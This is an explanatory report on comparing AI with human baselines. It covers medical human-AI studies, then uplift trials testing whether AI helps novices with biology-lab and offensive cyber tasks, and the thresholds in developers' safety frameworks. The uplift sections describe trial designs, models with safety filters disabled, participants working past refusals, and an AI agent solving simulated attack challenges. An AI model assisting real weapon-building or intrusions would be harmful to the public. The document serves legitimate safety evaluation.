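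The average loss is less certain than the table implies. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no overall effect. The baseline is also slightly too strict, because the higher of two measured scores is usually inflated by luck. If a person and an AI are equally good and each average comes from 50 independent scores, the higher average will exceed their true level by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is much too little to explain the loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

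The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis*, from October 2026, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Vaccaro and colleagues again found that, on average, people using AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was stronger alone, the people or the AI (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Few studies test the AI by itself, so the second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways. *AutoAnalysis* covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested are probably well behind today's.

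Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 42 studies, in which language models improved physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 0.22 standard deviations. This small gain could mean that the models were only slightly more accurate than the physicians, or that they were much more accurate but the physicians ignored their answers. Telling these explanations apart requires testing the models alone.

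### HealthBench and two generations of models

HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical conversations, includes scores for physicians writing answers alone, physicians editing a model's answers, and models alone. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to build the test's 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers against detailed criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that with models from September 2024, physicians' own answers scored lowest, but physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them.

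By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians without any editing. A simple model for right-or-wrong answers shows how people's contribution can disappear without their getting any worse at checking. If a person corrects a share *c* of the AI's wrong answers and spoils a share *r* of its right ones, then

human contribution = *c*(1 − *A*) − *rA*.

Suppose a person reviewing an AI's answers corrects 30% of the wrong ones (*c*) and spoils 5% of the right ones (*r*). The person adds 5.5 percentage points to the accuracy of an AI that is right 70% of the time, but takes 1.5 points away from one that is right 90% of the time, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The net effect is zero when the AI's accuracy is *A* = *c* ÷ (*c* + *r*), or about 86%. In practice it may reach zero at a lower accuracy, since the errors that a better AI still makes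 are probably harder to notice.

OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, so the format may favour AI. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agree with one another, but it also graded its own answers and may give higher scores to its own style.

OpenAI reports a HealthBench score of 67% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, up from 60% for o3. On a harder test, HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 and physicians 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. These physicians had unlimited time and internet access, and about a third of the examples came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses. The result is strong evidence that GPT-5.4 writes better answers than physicians working without it. Scoring GPT-5.4's answers after physicians edit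 them would show whether physicians can still improve them.

### Normal practice as the control condition

Hospitals deciding whether to adopt AI need to compare it with what they do now. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. The AI sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

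In the trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, affected 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its main aim of showing that interval cancers were not much more common with AI, but it did not show that they were less common.

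The detection rates count only cancers found at screening or in the following interval. Together with the interval cancer rates, they imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra 1.4 cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Some would probably have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. The higher detection rate is therefore good evidence that radiologists find more cancers with AI, but weaker evidence that they save more lives.

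At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't test AI alone. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that an earlier analysis found a 44% cut in reading workload, which works out to roughly 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2. This supports using fewer radiologists for screening but isn't evidence for using none. Testing that would have required a third group in which the AI cleared some scans by itself. The trial also doesn't measure how much AI improves an individual radiologist's performance, because it added the AI and removed most second readings at the same time.

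### Doctors without their references

A much-publicised comparison in diagnosis used conditions further from normal practice. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors. The study turned difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation where the participant asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. Twenty-one generalist physicians from the United States and Britain diagnosed an average of 20% of cases correctly, compared with 80% for MAI-DxO, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting.

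The physicians weren't allowed to use search engines, language models or other outside sources. Nori and colleagues banned these mainly because the original cases are online, so a search could have revealed the answer, and because some search engines show AI-written summaries. The ban makes sense for measuring what physicians know, but the researchers acknowledge that physicians normally look things up, consult colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists.

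An October 2026 version of the study, published in *Science*, added a group of physicians who could use reference materials. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that they scored 36% and the AI scored 83%. Physicians without references scored 22%, according to the Korean press report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). References cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. If any physicians found the published case, 36% is too high and the AI's real lead is larger. The original study's ban on references made the comparison less realistic, but it doesn't explain most of the gap.

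Critics have a stronger objection about who took part. 박 cites the technology site TechCrunch, which pointed out that specialists or teams usually handle such cases in hospitals. Nori and colleagues had already asked whether to compare AI with one physician or with a whole hospital team. They defend their comparison by arguing that nobody could master the full range of these cases, and that the results are especially relevant to clinicians in remote or poorly resourced places. A lone generalist is the right baseline for a patient who can't see anyone else, but a large hospital should compare the AI with its specialists.

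Neither group of physicians used MAI-DxO, so their scores can't show whether physicians using it would do better than it does alone. Nori and colleagues also included no healthy patients, so they couldn't measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. Ruling out disease is a large part of a generalist's work, and a physician might contribute more there than on rare diseases.

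### Consultants doing data science

People are most likely to contribute where AI can't do the work alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom couldn't code. They randomly assigned some consultants to use GPT-4, ChatGPT's latest model at the time, and gave them 20 minutes of training in it. The control group got equally long training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two data-science tasks, which the researchers had designed so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone.

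Consultants with ChatGPT beat the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on a prediction problem. As a group, they did not match expert data scientists who worked without AI, though those who already had some coding skill matched the experts on coding and statistics. Even these consultants probably wouldn't match data scientists who also had ChatGPT.

The choice of tasks made a positive human contribution nearly certain, much as in *CentaurEval*. A newer model might solve the same tasks alone, and the consultants could then add nothing or make its answers worse. The trial is better evidence about uplift, but it could score only the 487 people who submitted work. If consultants who struggled were more likely to give up in one group than in the other, the measured gains would be too high or too low.

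The gains also depended on having ChatGPT. When the consultants later answered technical questions without it, those who had used it earlier did no better than the control group. An employer could therefore staff a data-science project with consultants who use AI, but would be wrong to assume that they had learned data science.

### Training, over-reliance and the interface

People who could add something to the AI's work can still score badly with it because they use it badly. Some rely on it too much and accept its mistakes, while others rely on it too little, like the physicians in the trial by Wu and colleagues who left out the AI's valuable recommendations. Either habit can make people with AI score lower than the AI alone, as many novices did in biology tests.

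The interface may affect which mistakes people make. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* analyses data from 667 people who could discuss questions with GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. Participants improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone. With GPT-4o, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%.

The same paper reanalyses an experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions either alone or with an AI's advice and explanation, which they couldn't reply to. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. People with the advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whether to choose their own answer or the AI's. The two experiments used different questions and AI systems, so conversation may not account for the whole difference.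 But a study that gives people only fixed advice could easily understate what they would contribute in a conversation.

Training can help, though a short course may not be enough. After the consultant trial, people who had trained with ChatGPT and used it were worse than the control group at guessing which problems it could solve. Professional skill doesn't guarantee that someone will work well with AI either. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to how well they did alone. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew benefited more from it, but were no better at solving problems alone.

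An evaluator who wants to know what people could add to an AI's performance should let them practise with the AI and show them where it fails. To predict what will happen in a particular workplace, the evaluator should use the training and software that workers there will have. Both kinds of study should report results separately for cases the AI got right and wrong. A person who corrects ten of the AI's errors and introduces ten others leaves the overall score unchanged, but better training might help them a great deal.

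### Who should check the work

Even a sound finding that people add nothing to an AI's average accuracy doesn't settle whether someone should check its work, because average accuracy counts all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very costly errors. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and makes 20 errors, of which 18 cost $1,000 each and two cost $1 million each. A checker catches the two $1 million errors, misses the other 18 and changes ten right answers to wrong ones, which cost $1,000 each. The number of errors rises from 20 to 28, but their total cost falls from about $2 million to $28,000.

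| | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 98.0% | $2,018,000 |
| AI with the checker | 97.2% | $28,000 |

The human checker lowers accuracy by 0.8 points but saves almost $2 million before wages. A typical test could easily miss this saving, because if disasters occur in two of every 1,000 cases, a test of 200 cases has about a 67% chance of containing none.

A test may also leave out the part of the job where people contribute most. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options, which a diagnosis score doesn't measure. People who check AI output also need to keep their skills. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Doctors who relied on AI for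 years might no longer be able to catch the errors they catch today.

Test scores don't determine who should be responsible for a medical decision. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the American Medical Association insists that doctors remain central to patient care. Patients need someone who can explain a decision and someone who will compensate them if it was negligent. A doctor, a hospital or an AI developer could have these duties.

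But a doctor who is responsible for an AI's decisions isn't necessarily good at checking them. If doctors' corrections do more harm than good, requiring doctors to approve every decision would leave patients worse off and blame doctors for a system they can't improve. A hospital could instead remain responsible for the results and have doctors review the kinds of cases where their review reduces harm, plus a random sample of the rest to catch new failures.

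## Trials of whether AI helps novices with dangerous tasks

AI could help untrained people cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Researchers study this risk with uplift trials, in which they randomly assign novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI, and give everyone the same task.

The control group can use the internet because a would-be attacker could too. Researchers can't safely ask anyone to make a weapon, so they pick a harmless task that they think requires similar skills. How much they can learn about real danger depends on how well that task substitutes for the dangerous one.

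### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In February 2026, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports what was then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They were randomly assigned, 77 to the internet plus AI and 76 to the internet alone. They worked in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

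Active Site modelled the tasks on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core workflow consisted of keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Active Site used a harmless virus and unrelated materials for each task. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

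People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters switched off. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out during the 39-day trial, and the group got access to them on days 28 and 35. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had AI.

| Outcome | Internet plus AI | Internet only | Ratio |
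|---|---|---|---|
| Core workflow | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences among all participants was statistically significant. The tasks included a pipetting exercise and a measurement task. The gap in cell culture came close to significance (*p* = 0.059). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The gap was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but leaving people out after randomisation can make the groups less comparable. Active Site also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, so one result near the 5% level is weak evidence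 by itself.

Other measures make a real benefit in cell culture more plausible. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Active Site also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear in every step and anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones.

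AI helped least with assembling DNA. People with AI requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

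### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect"

The number of people who completed the core workflow differed by only one between the groups, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the control group's rate.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than anyone expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people per group needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is about

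*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 40% | 70 |
| 5% | 20% | 70 |
| 55% | 69% | 185 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |

Active Site's trial had fewer than a fifth of the participants it needed to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. Even the one-sided test it used, which looks only for improvement, would have required about 340 people per group. Active Site calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

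Showing that AI gives novices little or no help with dangerous tasks requires a different test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The Active Site trial can't rule out that AI doubles the success rate. If AI truly makes no difference to a 5% success rate, a trial would need about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 10%.

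The same guidelines recommend a *p*-value threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI has an effect. This reduces false alarms but would raise the required sample from 430 people per group to about 730. With the original sample, researchers would miss more real effects. That tradeoff is reasonable for a claim that AI improves productivity, but worse for a trial about weapons, where missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

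Active Site combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. Under this model, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

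The best guess is therefore that these models give a modest benefit, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely. But Active Site chose this analysis after the trial, and the analysis assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks. Few people completed the harder tasks, so the estimate for those relies heavily on results from the easier ones.

### Novices at a computer

In the same month, Zhang and colleagues reported a much larger uplift on computer-based biology tasks. They used eight tests, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming, and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the questions. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each.

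The 47 participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The ten were not randomised, but each alternated between working with and without AI and so served as their own comparison. Participants with AI could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The control group had ordinary web search.

Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight tests, and their overall accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The gain was still far larger than any Active Site found.

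On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 0.413, novices without it scored 0.104, and experts with internet access scored 0.310. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests both groups took. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so part of the novices' lead may reflect effort rather than ability.

Most novices seem to have added little to what the AI models could do alone. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 0.605 by itself, while novices with AI scored 0.422. Novices with AI did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, by 0.278 to 0.211. But a few participants found that test's questions posted online, and the researchers stopped using it early, so this result is weak evidence that the novices contributed.

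AI didn't help on a long virology task, where the control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, which may have removed the part of the work where AI helps most. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

### Why the two results differ

Both trials mostly used models from the first half of 2025, so the models don't explain the gap. Safeguards don't explain it either, because Active Site switched its models' filters off and Zhang and colleagues left them on, which should have made the uplift on computer-based tasks smaller.

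The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. A novice can copy an AI's answer to a written question, but has to carry out its laboratory advice by hand. Some of the skill this requires is tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching and practising and find it hard to put into words. That may be why participants valued YouTube so highly. Novices also struggle to spot bad advice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake does more harm in a laboratory, where it can waste days of work, than on a test, where it loses a mark.

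Another difference is that Zhang and colleagues scored each question, while Active Site's main outcome required people to succeed at three hard tasks. If a novice had an independent 40% chance of succeeding at each task, their chance of completing all three would be 6.4%. If AI raised each chance to 50%, the chance of completing all three would roughly double to 12.5%, but a trial the size of Active Site's would usually miss the difference. The same 10-point gain would be much easier to detect on a test with hundreds of questions.

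The length of the laboratory trial may also have narrowed the gap between participants with and without AI. Participants had up to 156 hours, so those without AI could learn from videos and from their mistakes. The AI group mastered cell culture about six days sooner, so a shorter trial might have found a larger difference in how many people succeeded.

Part of the contrast comes from comparing different statistics. On cell culture, AI multiplied the success rate by 1.25 but the odds of success by about 1.8, and only the odds figure is comparable with 4.16. More than half of the control group also succeeded at cell culture, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, their success rate would have been at most 1.8 times the control group's. On questions where the control group scores 5%, the score could rise twentyfold.

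The computer-based study is better evidence about whether AI gives novices specialist knowledge, and the laboratory trial about whether they can use it. A real attack would require both, along with steps that neither trial covered, such as obtaining a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which Active Site provided in the laboratory trial.

### Ten people and a case against hypothesis tests

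*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, which led its researchers to question whether trials like these should aim for statistical significance. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1.

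On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished the three-day task. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike.

Five people per group is too few for almost any test. If two or more of the five people without AI succeed, the difference would not be statistically significant even if everyone in the AI group succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept this, and argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for a yes-or-no test to be useful. They would rather record the number and kind of mistakes people make at each stage, and how AI changes them. They also recommend dividing a task into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.

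Close observation did reveal problems that success rates would have missed. While preparing for the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away with o1, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Such errors suggest where AI fails novices, and where a developer might reduce the help it gives attackers without much harm to other users.

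A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know roughly how much it helps, as well as how, so description can't entirely replace measurement. One trial can provide both. Active Site registered its main hypothesis in advance and also tracked participants' progress through each step, and the progress data turned out to be more informative. Testing more of the steps separately might have helped further, since participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

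### Developers' own trials

AI companies run uplift trials before releasing models, and these trials often cover planning instead of laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

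Earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. With ten people split into two equal groups, AI has to raise the average score by about two standard deviations for the study to have 80% power. A study that small can detect a very large effect, but a null result provides little reassurance that AI doesn't help.

Outsiders also have trouble judging these trials. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that developers' reports often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or drew up a detailed plan. Companies have good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of a weapons exercise could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement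 from it.

Many of the specialists consulted for STREAM called written planning tasks "highly dubious" as a stand-in for a real threat. Most attacks require a good plan, so a model that doesn't improve plans is probably less dangerous. But the laboratory trial suggests that novices may be unable to carry out a plan even when a model has improved it.

### Computer attacks, with and without a person

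The gap between planning and doing is smaller for cyberattacks, where AI can carry out the work itself. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

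Hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. If about half of the participants were novices, the 18-point estimate would have a margin of error of around 20 points, so it is compatible with no benefit or a very large one.

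AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them enough basic skill or motivation to get started, an effect they call "onboarding". Active Site's participants also started more tasks when they had AI. This help could increase the danger even if people who get started are no more likely to finish, because more people would get started.

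Novices who finished an attack were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, while technical participants who finished were 1.4 times as fast. These figures exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make the AI group look slower, and the true speedup would be larger than reported.

RAND then gave the same challenges to newer AI systems without human participants. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour. The human participants had been given eight hours. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of computer security, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

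This follow-up appeared four weeks after RAND published its report on the human trial, so the trial's reassuring result was soon out of date. The follow-up used different models and an agent that could act by itself, whereas the trial's participants had chatbots, so it can't show which change mattered more.

The study also has weaknesses as evidence about real attacks. No one was defending the target systems, and real defenders might also use AI. One model used progress left behind by an earlier model, so its recorded time and cost were probably too low. The researchers also operated the agent themselves, so they showed that an attack requires little expertise but didn't test whether a typical novice could set one up.

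### Keeping the comparison fair

Three publications offer advice on running such trials. An appendix to STREAM gives preliminary guidance based on interviews with people who have run uplift studies, which STREAM's formal criteria don't cover. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers and identified nine problems and nine possible solutions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts standards from medicine and other fields into 33 guidelines, though nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are better.

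All three address the difficulty of keeping AI away from the control group. Zhang and colleagues relied on Google's "Web" tab, while Active Site blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. Neither method filters out AI-written web articles. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions control conditions that allow only "2023 level online resources", but it is hard to limit participants to what was online in 2023.

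Participants may also break the rules. Someone in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but anyone with a phone can get a chatbot. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 40%, a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, and a tenth of the AI group never does. The control group then scores 25% and the AI group 38%, so the measured uplift is 13 points instead of 20:

measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − share of control group using AI − share of AI group not using it).

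A trial would need about 2.4 times as many people to detect the smaller difference. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusions, but others may have used it without saying so. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest monitoring people's devices, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating without losing pay.

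*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they broke the rules. Researchers shouldn't move rule-breakers to the other group or drop them, because they may differ from the rest. Researchers can also estimate the effect among participants who followed the rules as a secondary result.

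#### Training and safeguards

People who don't know how to use AI will get less from it. Most of the specialists consulted for STREAM think participants in a trial meant to estimate maximum risk should be experienced AI users or receive training. Training only the AI group could also teach those participants something about the task, so STREAM suggests training everyone. Active Site gave all participants four hours of general instruction before randomisation.

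Four hours may not have been enough. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to upload. Active Site also found that heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This doesn't rule out that better use would help, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how much AI helps people today with how much a model would help after people have had several years to get better at using AI. A trial with ordinary novices can measure the first, but to measure the second, researchers would have to train participants for much longer or recruit people who are novices in biology but experts with AI.

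Whether to leave safeguards on also depends on what the trial is meant to measure. A trial without safeguards measures what someone could do with a stolen model or after getting around its protections. Leaving them on measures the risk from the product as released, provided that participants try as hard to get around them as an attacker would. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. Safeguards may therefore be part of the reason the trial found little uplift, although Active Site also found little without them.

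Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. This is limited evidence that the safeguards are ineffective, because it relies on people mentioning a problem, and an exam question about biology may be less likely to trigger a filter than a request for help with a weapon. Randomising people to a model with safeguards, the same model without them, or no AI would measure how much protection the safeguards provide.

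#### Motivation and ageing models

Participants in a trial may be much less motivated than a terrorist, who may work on an attack for years. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends decent hourly pay plus bonuses for reaching milestones, but bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Most of the people answering written questions for Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage with no bonus. The researchers cite this as a reason to trust them not to use AI, but it also gave them little reason to work hard. Active Site paid a bonus and blocked the control group's access to AI, which is the better combination where researchers can supervise participants.

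Models can change during a trial, sometimes without anyone telling the researchers. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to answer. If all participants get an update on the same day, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of model versions. Researchers can avoid this by asking the developer for access to a fixed version. However, participants then can't switch to a better model when one comes out, as real attackers would.

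Results go out of date even when a trial uses a fixed version of a model. Active Site published its results six months after the last session, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Repeating an eight-week trial for every new model would be impractical. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large trials to find out where AI helps novices, then turning those points into simulated tests that evaluators can give to each new model. These tests would be much faster, but evaluators would need to check them against new trials from time to time, because a better model might help at different points.

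### What an uplift result supports

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a result with its limits. For the Active Site trial, it would read roughly like this: among novices in the Boston area, 5.2% of those given eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models without safety filters completed a three-part laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who had the internet alone, and the true ratio of the two rates could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Claims about other novices, other tasks or newer models need further evidence.

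A clear positive result supports a stronger conclusion than a null result. If AI helps novices with one realistic task, it can help at least some attackers. If it doesn't, it may still help with another task, since most harmful goals have several routes and a trial covers only one. An average can also hide the cases that matter most. In a trial with 77 people per group, each group has about a 54% chance of including nobody from a subset that makes up 0.8% of the population, but if thousands of people tried to use AI for an attack, dozens of them could belong to that subset.

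Novice trials provide little evidence about how much AI helps experts. It might help experts more than novices, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or less, because they already know much of what it would tell a novice. In the RAND trial, technical participants gained less than novices on the easiest attack, but almost nobody finished the harder ones, where experts might have benefited most. Measuring the effect on experts would require a trial with experts in both the AI and control groups and a task they find difficult.

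These trials are even weaker evidence about AI that works by itself. A novice's score with AI depends on whether the novice asks the right questions, believes the right answers and carries them out correctly. An agent that does the whole task avoids these obstacles, which is why RAND's participants could fail at attacks that a later AI completed for a few dollars. Laboratory work still requires a person to do the physical steps, so this problem affects the Active Site result less for now. That result would become much less relevant if attackers could use automated laboratories run by an AI.

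## How the baseline shifts and which one risk thresholds use

AI developers use trials like these, along with tests of AI working alone, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Several publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the precautions for each. The thresholds in these frameworks use phrases such as "significant uplift", which have no definite meaning until someone specifies whom the model helps, what tools those people already have, and how large an improvement counts. A model that triples a novice's chances of success compared with using a search engine may add almost nothing for a novice who already has last year's chatbot.

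### What the frameworks compare with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a fixed date for its baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help with creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for such weapons. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, and doesn't specify what tools these people already have. The higher one covers new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit a world-leading specialist. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023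 as an example of the baseline for this comparison.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm on a severe scale, "relative to a baseline without generative AI". This baseline has no fixed date, so it can include better search engines and laboratory software as they appear, but it always excludes chatbots.

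The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, companies must define their own measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities. The chapter lists human uplift studies as a possible evaluation method and analyses of other models on the market as a possible source of information.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Tools they already have | Fixed or moving |
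|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known weapons | People with a basic relevant technical background | Anything available in 2021 | Fixed at 2021 |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Fixed at about 2023 |
| Google, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Anything except generative AI | Fixed for AI, moving for other tools |
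| European Commission | The company defines its own tiers | The company defines its own tiers | Depends on the company |

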